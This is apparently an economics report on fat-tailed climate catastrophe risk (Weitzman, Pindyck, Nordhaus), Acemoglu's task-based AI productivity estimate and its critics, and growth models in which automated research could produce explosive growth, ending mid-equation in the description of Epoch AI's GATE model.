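Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepted that the distribution of future warming may well have a fat tail but denied that this was decisive. He pointed out that the argument has two tails, one in the probabilities and one in the utility function, where marginal utility goes to infinity as consumption goes to zero. He thought the second made little sense, because zero consumption means death, which is very bad but not infinitely bad, so marginal utility should stop rising at some point.

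Pindyck built a simple model in which warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1 / (1 + T). This is much harsher than DICE, since 10 °C destroys 91 percent of consumption. He compared two distributions for warming by the end of the century, both with about a 10 percent chance of at least 4.5 °C. The chance of at least 10 °C is 0.7 percent under a thin-tailed exponential distribution and 4.1 percent under a fat-tailed Pareto distribution. With risk aversion of 2 and no limit on marginal utility, average marginal utility is 13 for the thin-tailed distribution and infinite for the fat-tailed one.

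Pindyck then held marginal utility constant beyond some temperature. The table gives the averages that follow from his formulas.

| Warming at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption lost by then | Average, thin tail | Average, fat tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 °C | 83% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10 °C | 91% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 15 °C | 94% | 13.0 | 17.0 |
| 99 °C | 99% | 13.0 | 62.6 |
| No limit | up to 100% | 13.0 | infinite |

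When the limit is below about 10 °C, the thin-tailed distribution gives the higher average and so justifies more spending to cut emissions. The fat-tailed distribution puts more probability on extreme warming but less on moderate warming of 2 or 3 °C, which is already costly in this model. Pindyck also tried a thin-tailed distribution with the same 3 °C mean as the fat-tailed one. This thin-tailed distribution has an average of 25 with no limit, and the fat-tailed average exceeds it only if marginal utility keeps rising until about 26 °C.

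The row for 99 °C is physically absurd, but it corresponds to Weitzman's floor of 1 percent of today's consumption, and there the fat tail gives almost five times the average of the thin one. The table therefore supports both Pindyck's argument that a limit removes the infinity and Weitzman's that the answer then depends heavily on the limit.

Pindyck added that climate change competes with other possible catastrophes, such as nuclear terrorism or a very contagious virus. If there were twelve, and society would pay 10 percent of its output to avoid any one of them alone, the total would be 120 percent, more than it produces, so it would have to pay less for each. Weitzman had also discussed this problem and thought it was no reason to leave climate change out.

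Pindyck still thought the possibility of an extreme outcome was central to climate policy. In his view, a near-existential threat calls for action if it is not totally improbable, with or without a fat tail. He also agreed that if extremes are the only concern, a fat tail greatly strengthens the case for strict policy.

### Whether the result comes from the utility function

Some critics argue, in effect, that the theorem reveals more about a formula for wellbeing than about any danger in the world. In 2001, in work on growth models that made no reference to climate, the economist John Geweke had shown that constant relative risk aversion gives finite answers for some distributions and infinite answers for others that look almost the same. Weitzman credited Geweke with the first version of his example.

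Nordhaus illustrated the problem with an asteroid that society could deflect for 10 trillion dollars. With this utility function and η above 1, society should pay even if the chance of impact were one in 10^1,000,000. No real society behaves this way, and few people would think it should. The infinity in Weitzman's theorem also depends on consumption levels that nobody could survive.

Weitzman answered that changing the utility function does not help much, because the theorem holds for any function in which relative risk aversion stays above some positive number as consumption falls. In *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), he added that Nordhaus uses constant relative risk aversion in all of his own modelling. If that function is unreliable at very low consumption, the reassuring results of DICE are too, because they also depend on the choice of a function. He conceded that his mathematical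 form was somewhat arbitrary and said he cared far more about the ideas behind it.

Those who blame the utility function are right about the literal infinity, but their objection is weaker against the example with 10,000, which has no infinity and no power law. That example assumes only a one in a thousand chance of losing 99 percent of consumption. Anyone who rejects its conclusion has to argue either that the chance is much smaller or that the loss is less bad than the formula implies.

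### What is general and what is specific to climate

The general part of the argument requires that people learn the scale of a possible loss from limited evidence, have no solid reason to think the loss is bounded, and care increasingly about each further loss as they get poorer. The proof does not involve temperature. Weitzman said the theorem would not apply to a risk that affects only one small part of a person's or society's wealth, because the loss is then limited.

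To argue that warming meets these conditions, Weitzman took 22 studies of climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide, and read them as giving roughly a 5 percent chance of more than 7 °C and a 1 percent chance of more than 10 °C. He then allowed for gases that warming would release from soils and permafrost. Sensitivity is 1.2 / (1 − f), where f is the strength of feedback, so a small increase in f raises sensitivity a lot when f is near 1. Adding 0.067 to f turns 7 °C into 11.5 °C and 10 °C into 22.6 °C. He rounded these to a 5 percent chance of 10 °C and a 1 percent chance of 20 °C, and called the figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

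Nordhaus objected that averaging the extreme percentiles of separate studies exaggerates the tail, because combining independent evidence should narrow the range. He also used 400,000 years of ice-core data to argue that sensitivity is probably below about 12 °C. Weitzman replied that the studies were rival models, not repeated measurements of one thing, and that a 2 percent chance of exceeding 6.4 °C would still worry him.

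Weitzman thought a limit on temperature would not limit the harm, because nobody knows how much damage high temperatures would do. If the usual quadratic damage function and the exponential one he preferred both reduce consumption by 3 percent at 3 °C, then at 30 °C the quadratic reduces it by 76 percent and the exponential by 95 percent. With risk aversion of 2, marginal utility at 30 °C is about 17 times its level without damage under the quadratic function and 440 times under the exponential.

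He also argued that some hazards fit the theorem less well. Astronomers know a lot about how often large asteroids hit the Earth, and the chance of a strike is thousands of times smaller than the one he gave for extreme warming. Natural selection has already tried countless mutations, which gives some reason to expect that genetically modified crops will not overrun wild plants. These are cases with a large n or a large k. Weitzman put "runaway computer systems" on his list of perhaps half a dozen other candidates, and Nordhaus mentioned robots enslaving people, but neither analyzed the risk.

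A limited search found no paper that applies the theorem to AI. The theorem's general conditions look easy to meet, since no economy has gone through a transition to transformative AI and there are no direct observations from which to learn the spread of outcomes. It is much less clear whether the loss is bounded. Human extinction has to be handled separately in the utility function because it leaves nobody to consume anything.

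Very good outcomes have little effect on Weitzman's average. If AI had a 10 percent chance of making people 100 times richer, marginal utility in that case would be 0.0001, and the average would fall only from 1 to 0.9. A 0.1 percent chance of losing 99 percent of consumption would raise the average from 1 to 11. An economic model of AI can therefore produce a very wide range of growth rates and still leave out the large losses that matter most for this calculation.

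## Acemoglu's estimate: a small gain from adding up task savings

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2024) estimates that AI will raise US total factor productivity by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. This is one of the smallest published estimates of AI's effect on the economy, and one of the most cited. Daron Acemoglu, an MIT economist who shared the Nobel Prize that year, got the figure by multiplying four numbers, so it is easy to see why the result is small and which large results the method could never produce.

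### Hulten's theorem

The multiplication rests on a theorem that the economist Charles Hulten published in 1978. Suppose an economy spends 100 dollars, 5 of them on checking invoices, and AI cuts the cost of checking invoices by 20 percent. The same checking now takes 4 dollars' worth of work, and the people and machines behind the fifth dollar can make something else. Output rises by about 1 percent, which is the task's share of spending (5 percent) times the saving (20 percent). Over many tasks, the gains add up:

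gain in TFP = sum over all tasks of (share of GDP × share of cost saved)

AI would also change prices and move workers between tasks. The formula ignores both effects, which is safe if the change is small and the economy is efficient, meaning that the last worker hired adds the same value in every use. Moving a few workers then leaves total output almost unchanged. The formula treats a task the same way whether AI replaces the worker or makes the worker faster, because it counts only the saving.

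### The four inputs

The first input is the share of work that AI could affect. Eloundou and co-authors had GPT-4 rate 19,265 tasks from a US database of occupations by how much of each task could be done by AI and software built on it. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if AI could affect more than half of it, then weighted occupations by their total wages. The exposed share came to 20 percent.

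AI is worth buying for only some of the tasks it can do. Svanberg and co-authors estimated that computer vision would be cheaper than people in 23 percent of the tasks it could perform. Acemoglu applied this figure to all AI because he had no other source, and admitted that this was "not an innocuous step". Taking 23 percent of the 20 percent of tasks that AI could do gives 4.6 percent of the economy's tasks.

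Acemoglu estimated the saving per task by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, by Noy and Zhang, people finished writing tasks 40 percent faster with ChatGPT. In the other, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, customer service staff with an AI assistant worked 14 percent faster. He set aside a third, in which programmers finished an assignment 55.8 percent faster, because the assignment was narrow and the tool had been trained on just that kind of code. The average, 27 percent, is the saving on labour alone. Labour makes up 53.5 percent of costs in the exposed industries, so the saving on a task's total cost is 0.27 × 0.535, or 14.4 percent.

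The estimated productivity gain is 0.046 × 0.144 = 0.0066, or 0.66 percent over a decade and about 0.07 percentage points a year. Many people still quote 0.71 percent, from an April 2024 draft, which is higher because the draft used a labour share of 57 percent. Firms would also invest more as productivity rose, which would bring the gain in GDP to 1.16 percent, or at most 1.56 percent.

Acemoglu regards even this as an upper bound, because the experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn. Easy tasks, such as writing a standard subroutine, have a clear measure of success and a simple way to achieve it. Diagnosing a persistent cough has neither, so an AI system has to learn from what doctors usually do and tends to perform about as well as the average doctor. Acemoglu classed 73 percent of the exposed work as easy and guessed a labour saving of 7 percent for the rest, half of what the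 customer service experiment had found. These assumptions lower the ten-year gain to 0.53 percent. He also expected firms to adopt AI slowly, since fewer than 1.5 percent of US businesses had invested in it in 2019 and reorganizing work around a new technology takes years.

More optimistic inputs raise his estimate only a little. Adding the programming experiment raises it to 0.89 percent, and raising the profitable share from 23 to 30 percent gives about the same figure.

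### Other inputs in the same formula

In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) used the same formula with inputs based on their own reading of the evidence and estimated a gain ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Range that Aghion and Bunel consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks exposed | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.185 to 0.68 |
| Share of those where AI is profitable | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.23 to 0.80 |
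| Labour cost saved per task | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.40 |
| Labour's share of cost | 0.535 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | 0.7% to 12.4% |

Replacing the exposed share alone raises Acemoglu's estimate from 0.66 to 2.0 percent. Replacing the profitable share as well raises it to 4.3 percent, and also using the larger saving per task raises it to 6.4 percent. No single input explains the gap, and none of the replacements is absurd.

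Aghion and Bunel's strongest argument is about the profitable share. The 23 percent figure is the share that would be profitable at the computing costs of the time, and they point out that keeping it fixed for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. If computing costs fall by 22 percent a year, as one estimate suggests, the same study puts the share at about 50 percent. Acemoglu answers that data and programming also cost money, so the cost of performing a task falls more slowly than the cost of computing.

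Their exposed share of 60 percent is less convincing. It comes from research on the abilities that jobs require and is a share of tasks, which they assume is close to the share of GDP. On savings, they note that the customer service staff were 14 percent more productive in the first month but about 25 percent more productive after three months. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2024), an experiment with translators, adds that the 14 percent came from a model rolled out in 2020 or 2021 and that newer models had surpassed both systems behind Acemoglu's average.

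Aghion and Bunel also based an estimate on past technology booms instead of tasks. If AI raises productivity as much as electricity did in Europe in the 1920s, yearly productivity growth rises by 1.3 percentage points. If it matches the digital boom in the United States around 2000, growth rises by 0.8 points. Both booms ended, and Aghion and Bunel expect the AI boom to end too once firms have adopted the technology, unless AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas.

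### The ceiling

Labour's share is 57 percent, so if AI could do every task, were worth using in all of them, and cut the labour cost to zero, the formula would give a gain of 57 percent over ten years, or about 4.6 percent a year. This is the most the formula can give, because people cannot save more on today's tasks than they now spend on them. The formula also cannot give a loss, since at worst AI saves nothing.

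Acemoglu also fixes the list of tasks. His underlying model lets AI create new tasks or improve the whole production process, but he holds both constant for the decade. He leaves out AI's effect on science as well, because he thinks large advances are unlikely within ten years. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper claims to cover AI's macroeconomic effects and then drops the most important ones before calculating anything. That is a fair complaint about the scope of the title, but the restriction is easier to defend in a forecast of what the AI tools of 2024 would do by 2034.

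Another reason the model cannot produce explosive growth is that Acemoglu rules it out by assumption. In his equations, output is used to make machines and machines make output, so he has to impose a condition to keep this loop from making output infinite. The condition is reasonable when machines do a modest share of the work.

### Large savings and scarce tasks

Hulten's formula holds for small changes, but transformative AI would be a large one. The table compares the formula with the exact gain at different elasticities of substitution between tasks. It uses tasks that make up 30 percent of spending, the share implied by Aghion and Bunel's first two inputs, and assumes that workers and machines move freely to wherever they are most useful.

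| Fall in the cost of the affected tasks | Formula | Exact gain, elasticity 0.5 | Exact gain, elasticity 1 | Exact gain, elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.2% | 3.3% |
| 50% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 30% |
| 90% | 27% | 58% | 100% | 270% |
| 99% | 30% | 88% | 298% | 2,970% |
| 100% | 30% | 104% | no limit | no limit |

At a saving of 10 percent, the elasticity hardly matters, so it makes little difference to Acemoglu's result. At 90 percent, the formula's estimate is too low in every column because it leaves out the gain from using more of what has become cheaper. When tasks are complements, output still levels off at about double its starting level, because people have to do the other 70 percent of the work.

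The estimate depends heavily on the figure a modeller enters as the saving per task. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), a later experiment with consultants, data analysts and managers, extrapolated an average productivity gain of 175 percent per task and concluded that AI would raise productivity by about 20 percent over a decade. But a 175 percent gain means producing 2.75 times as much per hour, which cuts the labour cost of each unit by 64 percent. Entering 64 percent as the saving reduces the estimated gain from 20 percent to about 7 percent. The published 20 percent also matches the formula only if AI is profitable in every exposed task. If it is profitable in 23 percent of them, as Acemoglu assumes, the 7 percent estimate falls to 1.7 percent.

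Economists usually state the theorem in logarithms of productivity, which gives the figures in the elasticity 1 column. Compared with those figures, complementarity makes the gain smaller and easy substitution makes it larger, because spending shares change. In the example, a 90 percent fall in cost at an elasticity of 0.5 shrinks the affected tasks from 30 to 12 percent of spending, so further savings on them add much less. Baqaee and Farhi, who also showed how complementarity enlarged the loss from the 1970s oil shocks, worked out these corrections for efficient economies. They estimate that the same kind of shift, towards slow-growing sectors, took 20 percentage points off US productivity growth between 1948 and 2014.

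The same curvature affects the tails of the output distribution. In Baqaee and Farhi's simulations of ordinary business cycles, complementarity enlarges the effects of bad shocks and dampens those of good ones, so output has a fat lower tail even when the shocks are symmetric and thin-tailed. A model that only adds up savings cannot produce this result.

### Idle workers, market power and new tasks

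The efficiency condition matters most for people who lose their jobs. In Acemoglu's baseline, AI frees labour worth 0.66 percent of GDP, and output rises only because those workers go on to produce something else. If half of them never find other work, the gain is half as large. If none find other work, output does not rise, even though the cost savings are as he calculated.

Market power can make the economy's gain larger or smaller than the formula gives. A firm that charges far more than its costs produces too little, so the gain is larger if AI helps the firm expand and smaller if AI protects it from competitors. Aghion and Bunel worry about the second case because a few large companies already control much of the data and computing power that AI needs.

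New tasks usually add to the gain, and Acemoglu accepts that they could matter more than all the savings on old ones, but some do harm. He cites research in which students would pay an average of 53 dollars a month to keep using TikTok or Instagram while others used it, but would also pay 19 dollars a month to have everyone in their network, including themselves, stop using it. If AI-powered manipulation and cyberattacks brought in revenue equal to 2 percent of GDP with the same ratio of harm to revenue, measured GDP would rise by 2 percent while welfare fell by 0.72 percent. Acemoglu calls this calculation very speculative.

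### The evidence since 2024

Adoption still looked slow in early 2026, as Acemoglu had expected. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) cited Census data in May showing use below 10 percent in most sectors, and judged that the sceptics were ahead for now. The data do not directly test his 23 percent figure, because they count a firm that uses AI for one task the same as a firm that uses it for a hundred.

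Large savings on single tasks have not yet produced equally large effects on workers. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) reviews this research, including Danish administrative data showing that chatbots had only small effects on earnings and hours. It also cites a study that found German firms using AI were more productive, though they may have been better run to begin with.

Evidence on hard tasks is mixed. AI systems pass medical licensing and bar exams, but an exam has an answer key, so by Acemoglu's definition it is closer to an easy task than treating a patient is. His exposed share of 20 percent has become less outdated than his estimate of the savings, because the ratings already allowed for software that did not yet exist. By 2026, however, 20 percent was at the low end of some economists' assumptions. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*,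 an online calculator built on the formula, lists 20, 30 and 50 percent for the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues, whose results the formula closely approximates.

### How far the forecasts differ

*Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) collects 14 forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07 percentage points. The Penn Wharton Budget Model, which applied his framework to a wider range of exposed jobs, gives 0.15, and economists at the OECD give 0.25 to 0.6. Goldman Sachs expects about 1.5. A scenario by Korinek and Suh gives 18, and Epoch AI's GATE gives the highest figure, 30, which is more than 400 times Acemoglu's.

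Some of these numbers measure total factor productivity, while others measure output per worker or gross world product. Korinek and Suh's figure describes what happens if machines can do all work within 20 years, and they attach no probability to that scenario. GATE's lead author, Ege Erdil, has said that he does not expect 30 percent growth over the next decade. Even allowing for these differences, the gap is much larger than the ranges most authors give. The highest of Acemoglu's own estimates is less than twice the lowest, and the OECD's is 2.4 times. Aghion and Bunel's range is eighteenfold because they let three inputs vary at once. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) modelled 65 US industries separately and still found at most 0.9 points a year.

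AI Frontiers attributes the disagreement to differing views on whether AI will master hard tasks, how fast institutions will let firms use it, and whether it can automate innovation. The first two change the inputs to Hulten's formula and could explain estimates from almost nothing to the ceiling of 4.6 percent a year. Growth of 18 or 30 percent has to come from something the formula leaves out, such as machines that build more machines or AI that speeds up research.

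## Growth models that can run to infinity

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) reviews models of both mechanisms that Acemoglu's formula leaves out. In some models, capital can "self-replicate", and in others it can "self-improve" by doing research.

In the standard growth model, output needs both capital and labour, and most estimates put the elasticity of substitution between them well below 1. Adding machines without adding workers then raises output by less and less, and growth per person stops unless workers become more productive. If machines can do all the work, this limit disappears. Output is then A × K, where K is capital and A is annual output per unit of capital. When people invest a fixed share s of output, capital and output both grow at s × A. If they invest a quarter of output and each dollar of capital yields 40 cents of output a year, growth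 is 10 percent a year, ignoring wear and tear. That is several times the usual rate in rich countries, but it stays constant unless research raises A.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones combined the two in a 2019 paper that much of the later work builds on. In Jones and Tonetti's summary of it in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), AI takes over tasks on a fixed schedule, and the remaining tasks may hold growth back. But growth can become explosive if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

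### Infinity in a finite number of years

One equation is enough to show how this happens. Let A now stand for the general level of technology, set to 1 today, and suppose that its growth rate g rises with its level to the power e:

g = g₀ × A^e

Here g₀ is today's growth rate. If e is 0.5, technology that is four times as good grows twice as fast. Because A increases by g × A each year,

dA/dt = g₀ × A^(1+e)

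Dividing both sides by A^(1+e) and integrating over time gives A^(−e) = 1 − e × g₀ × t. Putting this back into the first equation gives the growth rate at time t:

g(t) = g₀ / (1 − e × g₀ × t)

The table starts from growth of 2 percent a year.

| Year | e = 0.5: growth | e = 0.5: level | e = 0: growth | e = 0: level | e = −0.5: growth | e = −0.5: level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 | 2% | 1 |
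| 50 | 4% | 4 | 2% | 2.7 | 1.3% | 2.3 |
| 90 | 20% | 100 | 2% | 6.0 | 1.1% | 3.6 |
| 99 | 200% | 10,000 | 2% | 7.2 | 1.0% | 4.0 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 2% | 7.4 | 1.0% | 4.0 |

When e is 0.5, the growth rate takes 50 years to double, then 25 years to double again, then 12.5, and so on. These intervals add up to 100 years, so the growth rate doubles infinitely many times within a century. Under ordinary exponential growth, each doubling of the level takes the same time, so the level never reaches infinity.

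If e is positive, growth becomes infinite in year 1 / (e × g₀), which is year 50 if e is 1 and year 500 if e is 0.1. If e is negative, growth fades, and if e is exactly zero, growth stays constant. Yet the three paths in the table look much alike at the start. In year 10 their growth rates are 2.2, 2.0 and 1.8 percent, and ordinary economic fluctuations could easily hide such differences. A decade of data would therefore reveal little about the sign of e.

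The historical evidence is mixed. Trammell and Korinek point out that growth per person in industrialized countries has been roughly constant for two centuries, which suggests an e near zero. But global growth has sped up over the past five centuries. They treat neither pattern as a reliable guide to the future.

### How automating research changes the exponent

In a model that Charles Jones published in 1995, the yearly flow of improvements depends on how many people do research and how advanced technology already is. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) applies this model to AI. It cites research on industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required ever more research effort because ideas get harder to find. With a fixed number of researchers, progress would have slowed, so e is negative.

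AI that does research supplies the extra effort. Better technology makes the AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements faster. Suppose e would be −0.5 without this loop, and the loop raises the growth rate by 0.4 percent for each 1 percent improvement in technology. Then e rises to −0.1, and growth still fades, from 2 to 1.7 percent over a century. If the loop raises the growth rate by 0.6 percent instead, e is +0.1 and growth eventually becomes infinite. Automating research causes an explosion only if the loop is strong enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

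Automating the production of goods makes the condition easier to meet. Capital then grows at s × A, so each improvement in machines permanently raises the growth rate, and the larger stock of machines can also do more research. In their revised review, Trammell and Korinek conclude that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth even without automated research. Automating research alone might not, though it would speed up the change. They add that wages could rise or fall.

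### Weak links

These results assume that machines do all or nearly all of the work. Jones and Tonetti study the transition to that point. In their model, all tasks are essential and complement one another, and they call such tasks "weak links."

Suppose that all tasks are equally important, the elasticity is 0.5 and a share f of the tasks becomes free. If workers spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks, output rises by a factor of

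(1 − f)^(−2)

Making half of all tasks free therefore raises output only fourfold. Output doubles because those tasks no longer use up anything, and doubles again because each remaining task gets twice as many workers. If the change took fifty years, it would add 2.8 percentage points a year to growth. Making 90 percent of tasks free raises output a hundredfold, and 99 percent ten-thousandfold, so most of the gain comes from the last tasks. The gains are smaller at a lower elasticity. At 0.25, freeing half of the tasks raises output about 2.5-fold, and freeing 90 percent raises it about 22-fold.

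The formula also shows how automation can go on forever without an explosion. If the share of tasks left to people shrinks by 1 percent of itself every year, output grows by about 2 percent a year. Output becomes infinite only if that share reaches zero.

Jones and Tonetti broke down the past 70 years of US productivity growth to see how quickly automation has moved. They found that machines had improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performed. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, 87 percent of productivity growth in the private business sector up to 2023 would have been eliminated. On their account, automating new tasks matters far more than improving machines at tasks already automated. They identified the tasks firms had automated in each year by querying ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a measurement they call "heroic". They mark the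 paper as preliminary and warn that its numbers may change.

They then simulated the future in a model where automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the whole private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075. If AI makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where automation has been unusually fast, income becomes infinite around 2060. This explosion happens only once the last weak links are gone.

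Critics mostly dispute the timing. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites an earlier version of the paper for the claims that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and that an explosion might become detectable after 2100. He attributes the gap between economists and AI researchers largely to the economists' belief in weak links. Bayesian Investor (2026), a blogger who had heard Jones speak, reports that growth reaches 13 percent by 2040 in the fastest scenario. The blogger expects at least 30 percent by then, believing that automation will come earlier than Jones allows.

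The elasticity is also uncertain. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.4 to 0.5 for capital and labour, but such estimates come from an economy in which machines can't do most human work. Trammell and Korinek discuss a model by Nordhaus in which AI raises this elasticity above 1, and accumulating capital is then enough to sustain exponential growth without new technology. The weak-links model also doesn't let people stop doing a task that has become too expensive, because its tasks are fixed and inventions only provide new ways to do them.

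In Jones (2026), *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up its risks. A powerful AI system that still leaves most tasks to people may add little to output, yet a criminal could use it to hack the financial system or a virology lab, and damage to a single essential link can greatly reduce output. In the two-task economy from the start of the report, cutting one task to a tenth reduces output from 1 to 0.18 at an elasticity of 0.5, but only to 0.43 at an elasticity of 2. The low elasticity that delays extreme growth therefore also makes such damage worse, although the paper's simulations don't include it.

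### Several loops at once

Anthropic and OpenAI have said that they plan to use their models to develop the next ones, as Davidson, Halperin and colleagues note in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*. But software research depends on other fields, such as chip design. A technical paper by the same economists, *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (2026), models a network of research fields that improve one another. It adds an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

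Two fields can speed up each other's growth even when growth in each would slow on its own. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a 1 percent improvement in software raises the yearly flow of software improvements by 0.7 percent and the flow of chip improvements by 0.4 percent, and that a 1 percent improvement in chips raises the chip flow by 0.7 percent and the software flow by 0.4 percent. Growth in either field alone slows toward zero, because the flow of improvements grows more slowly than the level. If both fields improve by 1 percent, however, each flow rises by 1.1 percent, which is faster than the level, so growth speeds up. With more fields, the test is whether the largest eigenvalue of the table of these effects, which measures their combined strength, exceeds 1.

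In a simple simulation that Davidson and colleagues calibrated to trends in AI progress, fully automating software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. They report that bottlenecks do not overturn this result if AI takes over tasks quickly enough. This is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's result, in which the last human tasks disappear slowly and delay the explosion. The six years begin only when software research is fully automated, which the simulation assumes.

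Forethought, a research organization, drew on mathematical work by two of the same economists, Basil Halperin and Thomas Houlden, to estimate the chance that each loop could sustain accelerating progress. It put the chance at about 50 percent for better software alone, about 65 percent for better chip technology alone, and about 80 percent for producing more chips alone. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimated a 60 percent chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress at the current pace into one year. These estimates are judgements about processes that nobody has yet observed at full strength, and they concern progress in AI, which may not carry over to the economy at the same speed.

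### Whether the loops are strong enough now

Cunningham, Halperin and colleagues tried to measure the current loop. They call AI progress a self-sustaining acceleration if it keeps speeding up without growth in human staff, computing power or other outside inputs. Fully automating AI research does not guarantee this, although the mathematician I. J. Good assumed it would when he predicted an "intelligence explosion" in 1965.

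Their basic condition is that the product of three quantities exceeds 1. The first is how much faster algorithms improve when research effort grows faster. Its value is about 1, because research effort and algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the computing power needed to reach a given capability) have both roughly tripled each year. The second is how much AI capabilities rise when algorithms improve. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that algorithms 2.7 times as efficient add about 6.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The third is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity. For the product to exceed 1, that gain has to be more than 1 / 6.5, or about 15 percent.

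Nobody has measured this gain directly, so Cunningham and colleagues approximated it from Anthropic's models. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies had found no clear benefit for engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. That is about 9 percent a point, which is below the threshold. Reaching 15 percent a point would have taken a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the loops are not currently strong enough. They add that the gain per point is probably rising, in which case an average over the whole period would understate its latest value.

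The threshold is as uncertain as the gain. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency comes from a 2024 estimate, but Cunningham and colleagues also list a 2026 estimate of a tenfold improvement each year. If research effort still tripled, the tenfold figure would lower the threshold to about 7 percent, and 9 percent would exceed it. If efficiency improved only 2.5-fold, as another of their sources estimates for large models, the threshold would be 18 percent. Faster growth in research effort would also raise the threshold, and there are signs that this growth is speeding up. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. Changing one input to another reasonable value can therefore reverse the conclusion, as a small change in e did in the one-equation model.

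In a note published by METR (2026), an organization that measures the abilities of AI systems, two of the paper's authors described the calibration as "very loose" and as a first draft. They said they could not rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Even a loop that is strong enough today may weaken later. Suppose training an AI model takes two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Total efficiency can then at most double, as in the two-task economy, however good that process becomes. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt". Capabilities may also depend on algorithms and computing power together, so that better algorithms eventually add nothing until firms build more computers. Local opposition can slow the construction of data centers, and it led to the cancellation of at least 20 projects in the United States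 in the first three months of 2026.

They also distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise output elsewhere. AI could improve very quickly at tasks whose results are easy to check, such as optimizing code, while the rest of the economy changes slowly. Benchmark scores would then explode without a matching rise in GDP.

### What an infinite result can mean

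No economy can produce an infinite amount, so a model's equations must stop describing the world before the date at which they reach infinity. They may still be informative about the years before that date, when output is still finite. In the example with e at 0.5, growth passes GATE's 30 percent a year in year 93. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of about a 50 percent chance that growth would rise at least tenfold if AI came to match skilled people at all cognitive tasks this century. A tenfold rise from 2 percent would bring growth to 20 percent, which the example reaches in year 90.

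If output rises in step with technology, physical limits would end the example's acceleration at different points. If factories and robots need a year to build copies of themselves, output cannot double much more than once a year. Growth in the example exceeds that speed in year 97, when output is about 1,200 times its starting level. After that, growth could stay very fast but could not accelerate. Energy limits the level of output rather than its growth rate. The sunlight that reaches the Earth carries somewhat less than 10,000 times the power that people now use, so an economy that used as much energy per dollar as today's would reach that limit around year 99. Using a tenth as much energy per dollar would postpone the date by only about eight months, because output is growing so fast by then.

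Software research has its own limits. According to Davidson and Houlden, how far a software explosion can go depends on the initial speed-up from automation, the returns to further research and the distance to the fundamental limits of computational efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues expect that power, capital or the size of the economy might restrict computing power much sooner. With any such limit, the path accelerates, slows and levels off. How far it goes then depends mostly on the limit, which the simplest growth models leave out, while e mainly determines how soon the economy gets there.

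If a model gives even a one in a million chance of infinite income, average income is infinite, so the average cannot distinguish a likely explosion from a very unlikely one. Whether average wellbeing has the same problem depends on η, the measure of risk aversion in Weitzman's model. If η is 1, it does, because infinite income is infinitely good. If η is 2, wellbeing has an upper limit, and going from today's income to infinite income raises it by exactly as much as halving today's income lowers it.

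## GATE: an integrated assessment model of AI automation

GATE (the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) includes a feedback loop in which higher output leads to better AI, which raises output further. This loop makes output infinite in some growth models, but GATE's output stays finite because the model limits chips, algorithms and total computing power. Epoch AI released GATE in March 2025, with an online version in which anyone can change the inputs.

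### From money to computing power

GATE measures AI progress by effective compute, the number of calculations AI chips can do in a year multiplied by the efficiency of the software running on them. An algorithm that gets the same result from half the calculations doubles effective compute. Spending on more chips, chip research or software research can raise effective compute.

Software efficiency, S, starts at 1 in 2025 and grows each year at the rate

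g = θ × S^(−0.32) × R^0.14 × Λ

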